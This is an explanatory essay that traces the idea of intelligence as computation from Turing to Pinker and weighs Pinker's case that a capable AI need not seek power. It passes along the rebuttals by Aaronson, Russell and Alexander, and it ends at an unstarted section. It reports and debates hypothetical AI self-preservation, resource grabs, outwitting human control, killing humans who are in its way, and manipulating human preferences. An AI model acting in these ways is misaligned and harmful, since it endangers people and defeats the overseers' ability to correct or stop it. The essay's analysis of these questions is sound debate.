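# Does treating intelligence as information processing tell us how AI will behave?

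## What it means to say that intelligence is information processing

In the philosophy of mind and computer science, the claim that intelligence is information processing means that a system is intelligent because of how it takes in information, stores it, transforms it by definite rules and acts on the results. Nerve cells and transistors can both do this, so on this view people can build intelligent machines. The idea is usually associated with the British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954), who worked out what it means for a machine to calculate in a 1936 paper and asked whether machines can think in a 1950 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he used the mathematics of the earlier paper to approach the old problem of mind and body in the later one.

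People who accept the claim that intelligence is information processing draw opposite conclusions from it about artificial intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker finds it reassuring because, if intelligence means working out means to ends, a machine can be highly intelligent without wishing to dominate anyone. The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris also accepts the claim, but expects that machines will surpass their makers and may escape human control. The philosopher John Searle rejects it and holds that a computer has no goals of its own. The claim covers several narrower claims of very different strength, which need to be separated before anyone can judge between these views.

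### Turing's machine

Computation is the transformation of states or symbols by definite rules, regardless of the material that carries it out. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, gave this idea the form that textbooks still use. He imagined a machine with a paper tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite list. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules specifies what to print or erase, which way to move, and which state to enter next.

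One of Turing's example machines prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 forever. It has a single state, which he labelled b, and three rules.

| Scanned square | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| blank | prints 0 | b |
| 0 | moves two squares right, prints 1 | b |
| 1 | moves two squares right, prints 0 | b |

The machine starts on an empty tape. The scanned square is blank, so the machine prints 0 and stays where it is. The square now holds a 0, so the machine moves two squares right and prints 1. It is now on a square that holds a 1, so it moves two more squares right and prints 0, and so on without end. Turing kept every other square free for rough notes that a machine could later erase.

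He also gave a four-state machine for the same sequence. It prints 0 in the first state, moves right in the second, prints 1 in the third, moves right in the fourth, and then repeats, never returning to a square it has printed on. It keeps track of which digit comes next by changing state, while the other machine does so by reading the tape. Someone who saw only the printed digits could not tell which machine was running.

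Turing saw that a machine's rules are also marks on paper, which another machine could read. He coded state number 1 as DA, state number 2 as DAA and so on, a blank as D, the symbol 0 as DC and the symbol 1 as DCC. The opening rule of the four-state machine (in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right, go to state 2) then becomes DADDCRDAA. The coded rules, written one after another, give a complete description of the machine on a single line. Turing then worked out the table for a single machine that reads any such line from the start of its tape and computes the sequence the described machine would compute. It writes out the described machine's whole situation (tape, state, position), finds the rule that applies, writes out the next situation, and repeats.

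This is the universal machine, a machine that can carry out any computation that any Turing machine can, given the right program and enough memory and time. The description on the tape is what people now call a program. (The same paper holds a proof that no machine can tell, for every other machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol.)

### From the clerk to the mind

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and Turing defended his machine by describing how such a clerk works. The clerk writes symbols on squared paper. The set of symbols must be finite, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. The clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance. For example, nobody can immediately see whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The clerk also has a finite number of "states of mind". Each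 elementary step changes one symbol or shifts attention a short distance, and the symbols in view and the state of mind together determine the next step. A machine can do the same work if it has a state corresponding to each of the clerk's states of mind.

Turing gave another version for readers uneasy about states of mind. In it, the clerk does only one step at a sitting, then leaves and forgets the work, leaving behind a note with instructions for carrying out the next step and writing the next note. The note does everything the state of mind did, so the account no longer involves any psychology.

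According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, the formalism covers anything a human being could do when carrying out a definite method. Turing admitted that the arguments for this are bound to be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", but the American logician Alonzo Church lent it support by reaching an equivalent definition independently. The claim, now called the Church–Turing thesis, has held up well. It applies to people following a definite method, as in long division, and does not imply that recognising a face or wanting food works the same way. To conclude that thinking is computation, one must also assume that the brain works by rules, even when the person is not aware of any.

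In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts idealised the neuron as a unit that either fires or does not at each tick of a clock. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fired at the previous tick and no inhibitory input did. A unit with two excitatory inputs computes "and" if its threshold is two and "or" if its threshold is one. An inhibitory input supplies "not". Networks of these units can compute any function of propositional logic, and McCulloch and Pitts said that with a tape attached they can compute whatever a Turing machine can. Real neurons are much more complicated, so the result shows only that a network of simple cells could compute. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, notes that the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini credits McCulloch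 and Pitts, rather than Turing, with the first modern computational theory of mind.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, argued that it has no theoretical importance that brains and modern computers both use electrical signals. People in his day made much of the resemblance, which he called a superstition. His example was the Analytical Engine, a calculating machine that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century and never finished. It was to run on wheels and cards. Without electricity it would have been slow, perhaps a hundred times slower than the computer then working at Manchester. But it would have been a universal machine, and any universal machine can do the work of any other if it has enough storage and time.

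In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam turned this indifference to material into an account of mental states, which goes by the name of functionalism. On Putnam's account a state is a pain, or a belief, because of the role it plays: what brings it about, which other states it leads to, what behaviour comes of it. His model was the Turing machine's table. State 1 of the four-state machine above is simply whatever, on a blank square, prints 0, moves right and gives way to state 2, and it makes no difference whether a cogwheel or a transistor does it. His best-known argument concerned the octopus. An octopus presumably feels pain, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if its brain and a human brain had a single chemical state in common whenever either was hurt. They could more easily share an organisation. One program can run on many materials, and so, if Putnam was right, can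 one kind of mind. (Putnam himself gave the theory up in the 1980s.)

It was still unclear how a machine could think, since thoughts are about things and follow from one another because of what they mean, while a machine responds only to the shapes of its symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed an answer in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Suppose a device holds one string of symbols that stands for "if it is raining, the match is off" and another that stands for "it is raining". Following a rule, the device checks whether the second string matches the "if" part of the first and, if it does, copies out the rest, "the match is off". The rule depends only on the shapes of the symbols, but whenever the two original strings are true, the new one is true as well. Fodor thought that mental processes work like this throughout, on symbols with something like grammar.

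The computational theory of mind holds that thinking is a kind of computation carried out by a physical system. Fodor later came to doubt that it could explain all of thinking, and *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Pinker's 2005 reply to him, restated the theory in a form meant to withstand those doubts. In Pinker's version, knowledge and goals are patterns in bits of matter. One pattern causes another, and the physical design ensures that the changes follow the laws of logic, statistics, or cause and effect, so that accurate beliefs produce further accurate beliefs. He insists that this does not make the mind a Turing machine. He also counts as computers analogue devices such as slide rules, systems that run many processes in parallel, and systems that deal in degrees of truth.

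Pinker lists several views that the theory of intelligence as information processing excludes: that intelligence comes from an immaterial soul, that it depends on the particular biochemistry of nerve tissue, that subjective experience is the only way to understand mental life, and that one can understand intelligence only through what mental states refer to in the world. People do hold such views, and Searle's is close to one of them. But the list concerns what intelligence rests on and has no bearing on what an intelligent thing will do. Pinker in effect grants this when he writes that he needs evolution to explain features of the human psyche that "could not be predicted from the mere proposition that the brain engages in computation". If that is true of the brain, it is hard to see why the same proposition should predict more about a machine.

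The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a scheme that makes the gap easier to locate. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits the rules of shopping, where the order of the goods doesn't change the bill and buying nothing costs nothing. The middle level is the representation and the procedure, such as decimal digits added from the right with a carry. The bottom level is the hardware, such as brass wheels or silicon. Marr called the top level "computational", which is confusing because the procedure in a Turing machine's table belongs to the middle level.

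Functionalism concerns the bottom level, where the hardware can vary while everything above it stays the same. Purposes belong to the top level, and we learn almost nothing about that level from knowing that a device computes. A cash register and a missile's guidance system both add numbers, but for different purposes.

### Purpose as feedback

Pinker's theory includes an account of purpose, but the slogan "intelligence is information processing" leaves it out. Pinker writes that beliefs are a kind of information, thinking is a kind of computation, and motives and desires are a kind of feedback mechanism, in which the agent senses the difference between the current state and a goal state and acts to reduce it. The ideas about beliefs and thinking descend from Turing, while the idea about motives and desires comes from a separate tradition, feedback control.

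A thermostat is the usual example. If it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, it compares the two numbers, finds a shortfall of three degrees and switches the heating on. It switches the heating off when the room reaches 20, and on again if an open window cools the room. It can do this without any information about windows because it responds to the shortfall, whatever the cause.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener came to the subject through wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. In 1943, the same year as McCulloch and Pitts's paper, he published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Scientists at the time distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to require a future goal to cause present events. The paper argued that purposeful behavior requires only feedback. A torpedo that homes in on a ship, for example,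 corrects its course using signals from the ship's current position. A clock, by contrast, has a purpose for its owner but does not steer towards any final condition. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow found feedback in the body as well. A patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to lift a glass of water to the mouth overshoots, overcorrects, then overshoots again and spills it, much as a badly tuned control system swings back and forth around its target.

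Computation explains inference and feedback explains purpose, but "intelligence is information processing" names only the first. A feedback mechanism does process information, as when a thermostat subtracts a reading of 17 from a setting of 20. But somebody chose that setting, and with a different one the same mechanism would have responded differently to the same readings. Turing came close to this point in 1950, when he wrote that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its own programs "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively", but he didn't say which purpose.

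### Three claims under one slogan

The slogan also runs together three claims that can be true or false more or less separately.

The most modest is the engineering claim that computation can produce intelligent behaviour. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with about a billion binary digits of storage would play his imitation game (discussed below) so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Whether a machine can do this has to be tested, and the answer does not depend on how people do it. Turing even raised the possibility that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does".

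A stronger claim is that human minds are computers, in Pinker's broad sense of the word. This is a hypothesis in psychology and neuroscience, and it could be false even if the engineering claim were true, just as aeroplanes would still fly if a theory of how birds fly were wrong. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Proudfoot quotes, calls a closely related claim the thesis of computational explanation. It holds that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognitive processes and behaviour.

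The strongest claim is that anything running the right program thereby has a mind. Chalmers calls this computational sufficiency, and infers from it that a model computationally equivalent to a mind will itself be a mind. The claim could be false even if brains compute, because a mind might also need something else, such as a certain chemistry. This is the claim Searle objects to.

The engineering claim is enough to raise the question of how an AI system will behave and what it will do to the world, though people who argue about dangerous machines often treat these claims as if they had to be accepted together. Turing's warning in 1951 that machines might one day take control relied on nothing stronger. Whether a machine has a mind matters for how people should treat it, and perhaps for whether its goals are really its own. But a proof that sufficiency is false would not by itself rule out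 anything the machine might do.

### Whether Turing believed it

Fodor liked the computational theory of mind and Searle did not, but both credited it to Turing. The engineering claim is certainly his. Whether the rest is his is less clear, because Turing said some odd things when he wrote about intelligence directly.

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing discussed the subject under the heading "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we are little tempted to see intelligence in it. Two people could therefore disagree about the same machine because one of them had found out its rules. He also proposed an experiment with chess. A rather poor player sits in one room and plays an opponent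 in another, who is either a second poor player or a "paper machine", a person working through a written chess program by hand. The first player may find it quite hard to tell which it is. Turing said he had tried a version of this.

In the imitation game, which Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman he can't see and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing offered this test in place of the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He didn't claim to have explained everything about the mind. In the same paper he said that there was something mysterious about consciousness, but that he could leave the mystery unsolved.

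Proudfoot thinks that the two most common readings of Turing's imitation game are wrong. One takes the game as a definition of intelligence by behaviour, and the other takes it as evidence about what goes on inside. If Turing cared only about behaviour, it is hard to see why he measured whether the interrogator is fooled, since interrogators may be gullible, or why he brought in deception and a human rival instead of setting the machine a list of problems. Against the second reading, the mathematician Max Newman suggested in a 1952 radio discussion that the test did not allow anyone to go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method, and Turing agreed. Turing remarked in the same discussion that once people can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, they regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking.

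She proposes that intelligence, for Turing, was like colour on one philosophical account, in which a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. Similarly, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game with no limits on subject matter. The phrase "in the actual world" excludes an imaginary machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation, because there are too many possible conversations for such a machine to exist. From this account she concludes that no inner process, computational or otherwise, is enough for intelligence. So although Turing called the brain a digital computing machine, she concludes that he was not a computationalist about the mind.

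This reading makes good sense of the 1948 and 1952 remarks, which the usual accounts mostly ignore, but it probably claims too much. Proudfoot herself says that the test gives only a sufficient condition for intelligence, so other conditions, such as having the right computational structure, might also suffice. To rule that out, she needs the observer's response to be necessary, and she bases that claim on sentences about what "we regard" as intelligent. Those sentences could just as well describe how people use a vague term of praise. A plainer reading is that Turing thought the word too vague to build a theory on and looked for a question he could settle by experiment. On either reading, he did not equate intelligence with information processing, and calling a machine "intelligent" does little to predict its behaviour. In 1948 he expected people to stop applying the word to a machine once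 they could predict what the machine would do.

### A formal measure, with the goal supplied from outside

Others have tried to take the observer out of it. The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected dozens of definitions from psychology and AI and boiled them down to one informal sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then wrote it as a formula:

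Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action (or the probability of each action). An environment μ is whatever the agent deals with, such as a maze, a card game, or a stock market. At every step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, and Legg and Hutter scale the rewards so that this total never exceeds 1. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that respect this limit. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ on some chosen universal machine, which measures how complicated the environment is. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit. The sum, Υ(π), is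 the agent's intelligence.

If the shortest program for one environment is 10 bits long and the shortest program for another is 20 bits long, their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. An agent that collects half the available reward in the simpler environment adds about 500 times as much to its score as it could by performing perfectly in the more complicated one. The score therefore favours an agent that first gets simple regularities right, though a high score still requires competence across a huge range of situations.

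Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every input. Worse, the weights depend on which universal machine one picks to measure program length. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that with a perverse enough choice of machine, a foolish agent can score near the top, and it calls the measure entirely subjective. An agent's score therefore depends on who chooses the reference machine, which fits Turing's view that the observer is central to the question of intelligence.

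The important symbol for arguments about how AI will behave is the reward, which is part of V and is set by the environment rather than the agent. An environment that rewards pressing the left-hand button and one that rewards pressing the right-hand button take programs of nearly the same length, so they count about equally. An agent scores well only if it can find out which environment it is in and press the rewarded button. The definition therefore includes much of Pinker's picture, in which intelligence is skill at reaching whatever target somebody supplies. Strangely, an agent that pursued a fixed aim of its own and ignored the rewards could be extremely good at achieving that aim and still get a low score, because the formula gives credit only for reaching the goal the environment supplies.

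## The argument that a thinking machine need not want power

If intelligence is skill at reaching whatever target somebody supplies, a machine could be highly intelligent without wanting power. Pinker has argued this for more than a decade. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he started from the computational theory of mind and concluded that current fears of computers running amok were "a waste of emotional energy". He argued the point at greater length in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a chapter of the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, where he traced the fear to a confusion between the computation that Turing explained and the control that Wiener explained. People who confuse the two assume that a machine with better beliefs will also have bigger desires.

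Put together, the two pieces make the following argument.

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means of reaching a goal.
2. The goal is not part of the intelligence and has to come from somewhere else.
3. In human beings, the wish to dominate rivals and amass resources came from natural selection, which is a competition.
4. Machines come from engineers and have no such history.
5. So a machine's intelligence gives no reason to expect that it will try to dominate anyone.

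Pinker credits the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume with separating goals from intelligence. Hume held that reason cannot specify the goals it serves. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis claims that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and Pinker considers it just a "fancy-schmancy" name for Hume's point. Bostrom is among the best-known people warning about advanced AI, so people on both sides of the debate share this premise.

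The argument works best as a reply to an analogy with human conquest. By that analogy, a machine more intelligent than us will presumably treat us as humans have treated other animals, many of which they domesticated or exterminated, and as technologically advanced societies have treated those they enslaved or destroyed. Pinker replies that intelligence and conquest go together in this record because natural selection gave humans both intelligence and ambition. Similarly, schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. If engineers produce intelligence another way, the history of human conquest is little evidence of whether ambition will come with it.

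Even among humans, intelligence does not always come with a desire for power. Pinker remarks that technological prophets rarely imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to annihilate innocents. He is partly joking, but women are as intelligent as men and commit far fewer murders. The argument is hard to fault as a reply to the analogy. It removes one reason for expecting machines to dominate us but does not address any others.

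### From "need not" to "will not"

Pinker goes from "intelligence does not entail a wish to dominate" to the larger conclusion that "we should not expect dominating behaviour". This changes the claim from what intelligence entails to what we should expect, and from a wish to behaviour.

One step in the argument goes from what intelligence entails to what we should expect. The definition of a car doesn't entail that it will kill pedestrians, but anyone who puts millions of cars on the road should expect deaths. Estimating how many requires facts beyond the definition, such as speeds, brakes and drivers. Similarly, the definition of intelligence doesn't determine what goals real machines will have, and natural selection is only one process that could give them bad ones.

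A person could deliberately give a machine a desire for power. Pinker considers an evil genius who builds an army of robots, but argues that he would need a thirst for mass murder, technical brilliance, a team of perfectly loyal and secretive accomplices, and a lot of luck, a combination unlikely enough to make the danger look small. Training could also be a source. In 2015 Pinker wrote of goals "programmed into" a machine, but developers now train language models on huge amounts of writing by people with the usual human ambitions. A model might learn to imitate those ambitions along with the grammar, and we can't tell whether it will from the fact that natural selection didn't shape it.

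The argument also shifts from what an AI wants to what it does. Pinker says his opponents expect AI to do to us "what we did to the dodos". But the sailors who landed on Mauritius had no particular wish to dominate dodos. They ate some of them, and the animals they brought ate the eggs. The dodos died out because they couldn't defend themselves against newcomers with other aims.

*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with a scenario that has the same structure. It comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and several others for the AI Futures Project. An AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, eventually finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment", and kills them with biological weapons. This may be far-fetched, but the AI kills people because they are in the way of another goal, not because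 it lusts for power.

Pinker could fairly reply that the sailors' appetites also came from natural selection, and that a machine need not want factories without end. The dispute then depends on how many goals would lead a capable machine to take resources or protect itself as a means to achieving them. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very many would. Pinker had addressed one part of this claim in 2020, so a commenter in an online discussion of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* was not quite right to complain that he had argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with it.

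In *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), published by the Future of Life Institute, Pinker spoke with Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Pinker said it is fallacious to argue that any intelligent system must preserve itself because it cannot reach its goal if it no longer exists. His iPhone, he said, does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings an intruder because evolution has programmed it to serve the colony.

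These examples show that a complex system need not protect itself. The iPhone is a weak example, though, because it does not plan towards a goal and has no information about how its own failure would affect one. The bee is a better example, but it gives up its life when doing so serves the colony, which is roughly what we would expect from the argument from means to ends.

### Gadgets, geniuses and cruise ships

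Pinker also doubts that any machine will have the kind of intelligence these scenarios need. In the 2019 chapter he calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", a collection of software modules, each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People have modules for finding food, winning friends and charming mates. Computers may have some of the same skills, such as recognising faces, and others that people lack, such as simulating the climate. On this view it makes little sense to ask when AI will "exceed human-level intelligence", because intelligence can't be measured on a single scale.

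Knowledge is another limit on what an AI could do. Pinker thinks that doomsday scenarios treat a future AI as if it were Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that calculates the whole future from the position and momentum of every particle. A real system has to learn about objects and people by dealing with them, one domain at a time and only as fast as events happen. It can't gain this knowledge sooner by running an algorithm faster. It would also need people to build its processors, supply its power and give it robotic limbs, and without their cooperation it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat".

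Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing, challenged the first part of this argument in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange he published on his blog. In it, Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". The same basketball strategy can be intelligent or stupid depending on whether a team wants to win or to lose on purpose, and on whether it plays under professional or college rules. Pinker infers that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that engineers will build better and better gadgets but never an all-purpose superintelligence.

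Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence, but offered an example. Pinker accepts the computational theory of mind, so he should accept that a computer could in principle simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. If the simulation ran a thousand times faster than the original and were given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others were added, and thousands of copies of them all worked together, they would soon be the leading intellectual force on earth.

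Pinker answered that nobody is building AI by copying Einstein, and that Einstein himself was no genius in many areas. In the early 1950s, for example, Einstein recommended world government as the only way to prevent humanity's destruction. Pinker also argued that searching a thousand times faster hardly helps, because the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, and that science needs particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, which can't be rushed.

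Aaronson called the point about searching a switcheroo, and he seems right. The simulated Einstein would have the real one's talent for finding shortcuts through the possibilities, as well as the extra speed. The point about experiments is stronger, at least for physics and medicine. It is weaker for programming or persuasion, where a system can try something and see the result almost at once. Neither man remarked that a simulated Einstein would break step 4 of Pinker's argument, since a copy of a human brain would inherit the motives that natural selection put there. Pinker would presumably answer that nobody has an economic reason to build one.

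Aaronson and Pinker continued their debate a month later in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, after the writer Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker himself defends general intelligence, or *g*, the statistical factor behind the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Pinker replied that *g* measures differences among people and does not explain how thinking works, just as a consumer magazine's overall rating of a car does not explain its engine. He compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision and great strength, and could recognise Superman, he argued, but separate machines fly, see X-rays and lift heavy things, and no single physiology called "superpower" lies behind those abilities.

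Aaronson thought Pinker was confusing whether we could recognise a thing with whether it could exist. If Pinker granted that we could recognise superintelligence, he needed some reason to think it physically impossible, and the limits of the human brain are not such a reason. The width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply limited its size, and evolution did not select it for algebra. Aaronson also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who doubts that one device could play music, send letters, keep a calendar and do difficult sums, since these abilities are so different. This is a good reply to Pinker in particular, because Turing's universal machine is such a device.

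Alexander took up the same point in his 2026 *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He recalls a 2017 spoof paper which argued that machines could never be larger than people, since size has many dimensions and a snake is long but not tall. But a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person, even though the word "bigger" is unclear when we compare a short, fat man with a tall, thin one. Alexander also cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering.

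Pinker could say of that factor, as he does of *g*, that it summarizes scores and is not a mechanism. Developers of better models tend to use more computing power and data, which would raise all the scores together. But a forecaster mainly needs to know whether the abilities rise together, and they largely seem to. Pinker's account of intelligence as a set of gadgets is a good warning against imagining an AI that can do anything, but it is much less reassuring about an AI with a great many gadgets, including those for breaking into computers and deceiving people.

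### Whether a badly stated goal refutes itself

Pinker treats stories about accidental disasters separately from the will to power. In these stories, somebody gives a machine an innocent-sounding goal and the machine pursues it literally. A machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, one told to make paper clips turns everything, including our bodies, into paper clips, and one told to maximise happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The value-alignment problem is the general difficulty of giving a machine goals that match what people want.

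Pinker calls these stories of AI disaster "self-refuting" because they depend on people being clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also depend on the AI being brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what anyone meant. He writes that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install, and he says the same of working out what a speaker intends.

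This fits badly with his claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence. Suppose a dam's control system has two options. It can open the gates fully, which brings the water to within 1 centimetre of the target level and floods 1,000 homes, or open them slowly, which leaves the water 50 centimetres off and floods none. Its designers have told it to choose the option with the higher score, where

score = −(centimetres off target) − w × (homes flooded)

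and w is how much each flooded home counts. If w is 1, the options score −1,001 and −50, and the system opens the gates slowly. If the designers forgot about the homes, w is 0, the scores are −1 and −50, and the system opens them fully. A more intelligent system would predict the flood more accurately. It might even find a way to reach the target level without flooding anyone, but with w at 0 it has no reason to look. And however intelligent it is, w has to come from outside, according to step 2 of Pinker's own argument.

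Understanding what people mean does not ensure that a system will do what they want either. A confidence trickster, for example, understands his victim's wishes extremely well but does not aim to fulfil them. A highly intelligent system would very likely know that its operators did not want the town flooded, but to act on that knowledge it would also need the goal of doing what they want.

Pinker uses "intelligence" in two incompatible senses. When he argues that a machine need not want power, he means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. When he argues that a machine would not flood the town, he includes caring about the things a sensible person would care about. In 2020 he said that a machine with a single goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent", but in 2022 he wrote that a goal is itself neither intelligent nor unintelligent. In his 2022 definition, he tries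 to resolve the difficulty by treating "a goal" as shorthand for several goals that trade off against one another, but those goals and their weights still have to come from outside.

Russell made much the same complaint in the Future of Life Institute conversation. He said that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving however we would wish, and that under this definition the only problem left is that nobody knows how to build such a thing. AI researchers know how to build an optimiser, a system that takes an objective and finds the best way to achieve it. The paper-clip story is a thought experiment about what happens when the objective is wrong, and Bostrom does not offer it as a likely end for the human race.

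Pinker replied that engineers never give a machine only one goal. Even a car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell called this a red herring. However many goals a system has, they add up to a ranking of possible futures, and the system behaves as if that ranking were its only goal. A list of a thousand things that people care about will still leave out some that nobody thought of. No such list mentions the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, but people would be very upset if it turned orange with pink stripes.

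Russell said that under fairly general conditions an optimiser will push things left off the list to extremes if doing so improves its score on the things that are on it. For example, suppose an optimiser has 100 factory workers to divide between making goods and cleaning up waste, and its score counts only the goods. The best score comes from putting all 100 on production and none on cleaning, even though the system has no goal of polluting rivers.

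Russell, following the inventor Danny Hillis, offered the fossil fuel industry as a real case. If we treat the industry as an algorithm that maximises profit, it has pursued a badly chosen objective for a century and outwitted everyone who objected. Pinker preferred a simpler explanation, that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. He may well be right about the history. But damage that nobody has to pay for has a weight of zero in the profit calculation, so his explanation is an example of the problem Russell described.

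Only a prediction about engineering remains of the self-refuting claim. A machine that could not balance several aims or understand an ordinary request would be useless and nobody would buy it, so developers will have to improve these abilities as they make machines more powerful. This prediction is reasonable and probably what Pinker had in mind, but it could turn out to be false, depending on how carefully people build and test their systems.

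### How far testing can be trusted

Pinker bases his confidence in testing on the history of safety. In 2015 he wrote that robot makers would need only the common sense that went into food processors, table saws and space heaters. In the 2019 chapter he adds that rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since peaking in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed the regulations and designs. He expects the same with AI, which he says people develop step by step and test before using.

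The safety record is impressive, but much of the improvement came from studying fatal accidents. That method works when each accident is small enough for the survivors to learn from it. People who fear an AI catastrophe worry that the first serious failure would be too large for that, and statistics about table saws cannot show whether they are right.

Russell doubted that even tests done before any accident could give much confidence. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications, he said, and still missed a fault that made some of the answers wrong. Trying to prove mathematically that the circuit met its specification would have revealed the fault. With a powerful AI, engineers would have to check the machine together with the world it acts on, and make sure that the two develop in ways people will be happy with. He has proposed building systems that are uncertain about what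 people want and so behave more cautiously, though he admitted that this approach can fail in its own ways. For instance, a machine might change people's preferences to suit itself.

Pinker argued that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee what a machine will do, it is also too complicated for the machine to outsmart everyone and defeat every attempt at control. This counts against stories in which every part of an AI's plan works perfectly. But a machine does not need to foresee everything to do great harm. It may only need to outsmart the people trying to stop it, and a powerful machine that misjudges the effects of its actions is also dangerous.

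Pinker also said that nobody needs to be warned against giving a machine an absurd goal and control of the planet. Russell replied that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's leading AI scientist, had told him that one would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about optimising for clicks, LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the incorrect objective. This is Russell's own account of an online argument, but it shows a capable company making the kind of mistake that Pinker thought too stupid to worry about.

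Russell and Pinker were closer on the likely outcome than their argument suggests. Russell did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, since he expected early warnings and, if necessary, strong restrictions. Pinker wondered whether he had overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. They disagreed mainly about whether it is useful to discuss extreme failures. Pinker said that if a tiny probability of an enormous loss were reason enough to prepare, we ought to prepare for toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding them, somebody should ask whether it was a good idea.

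Pinker still holds most of his position. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and repeated that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paper-clip machine. In his November essay he answers Alexander, who has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026) awards that phrase a point in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the dispute.

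Pinker has changed his mind on other matters. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays a report by The Decoder, he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. The unexpected capability doesn't affect the five-step argument, which concerns what intelligence implies at any level. The recklessness matters more to his overall case, because he relied on developers' good sense wherever the argument about intelligence was not enough. In 2015 he found it "bizarre" to think that the people building robots would not include safeguards as they went along.

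## The argument that a capable machine will seek power

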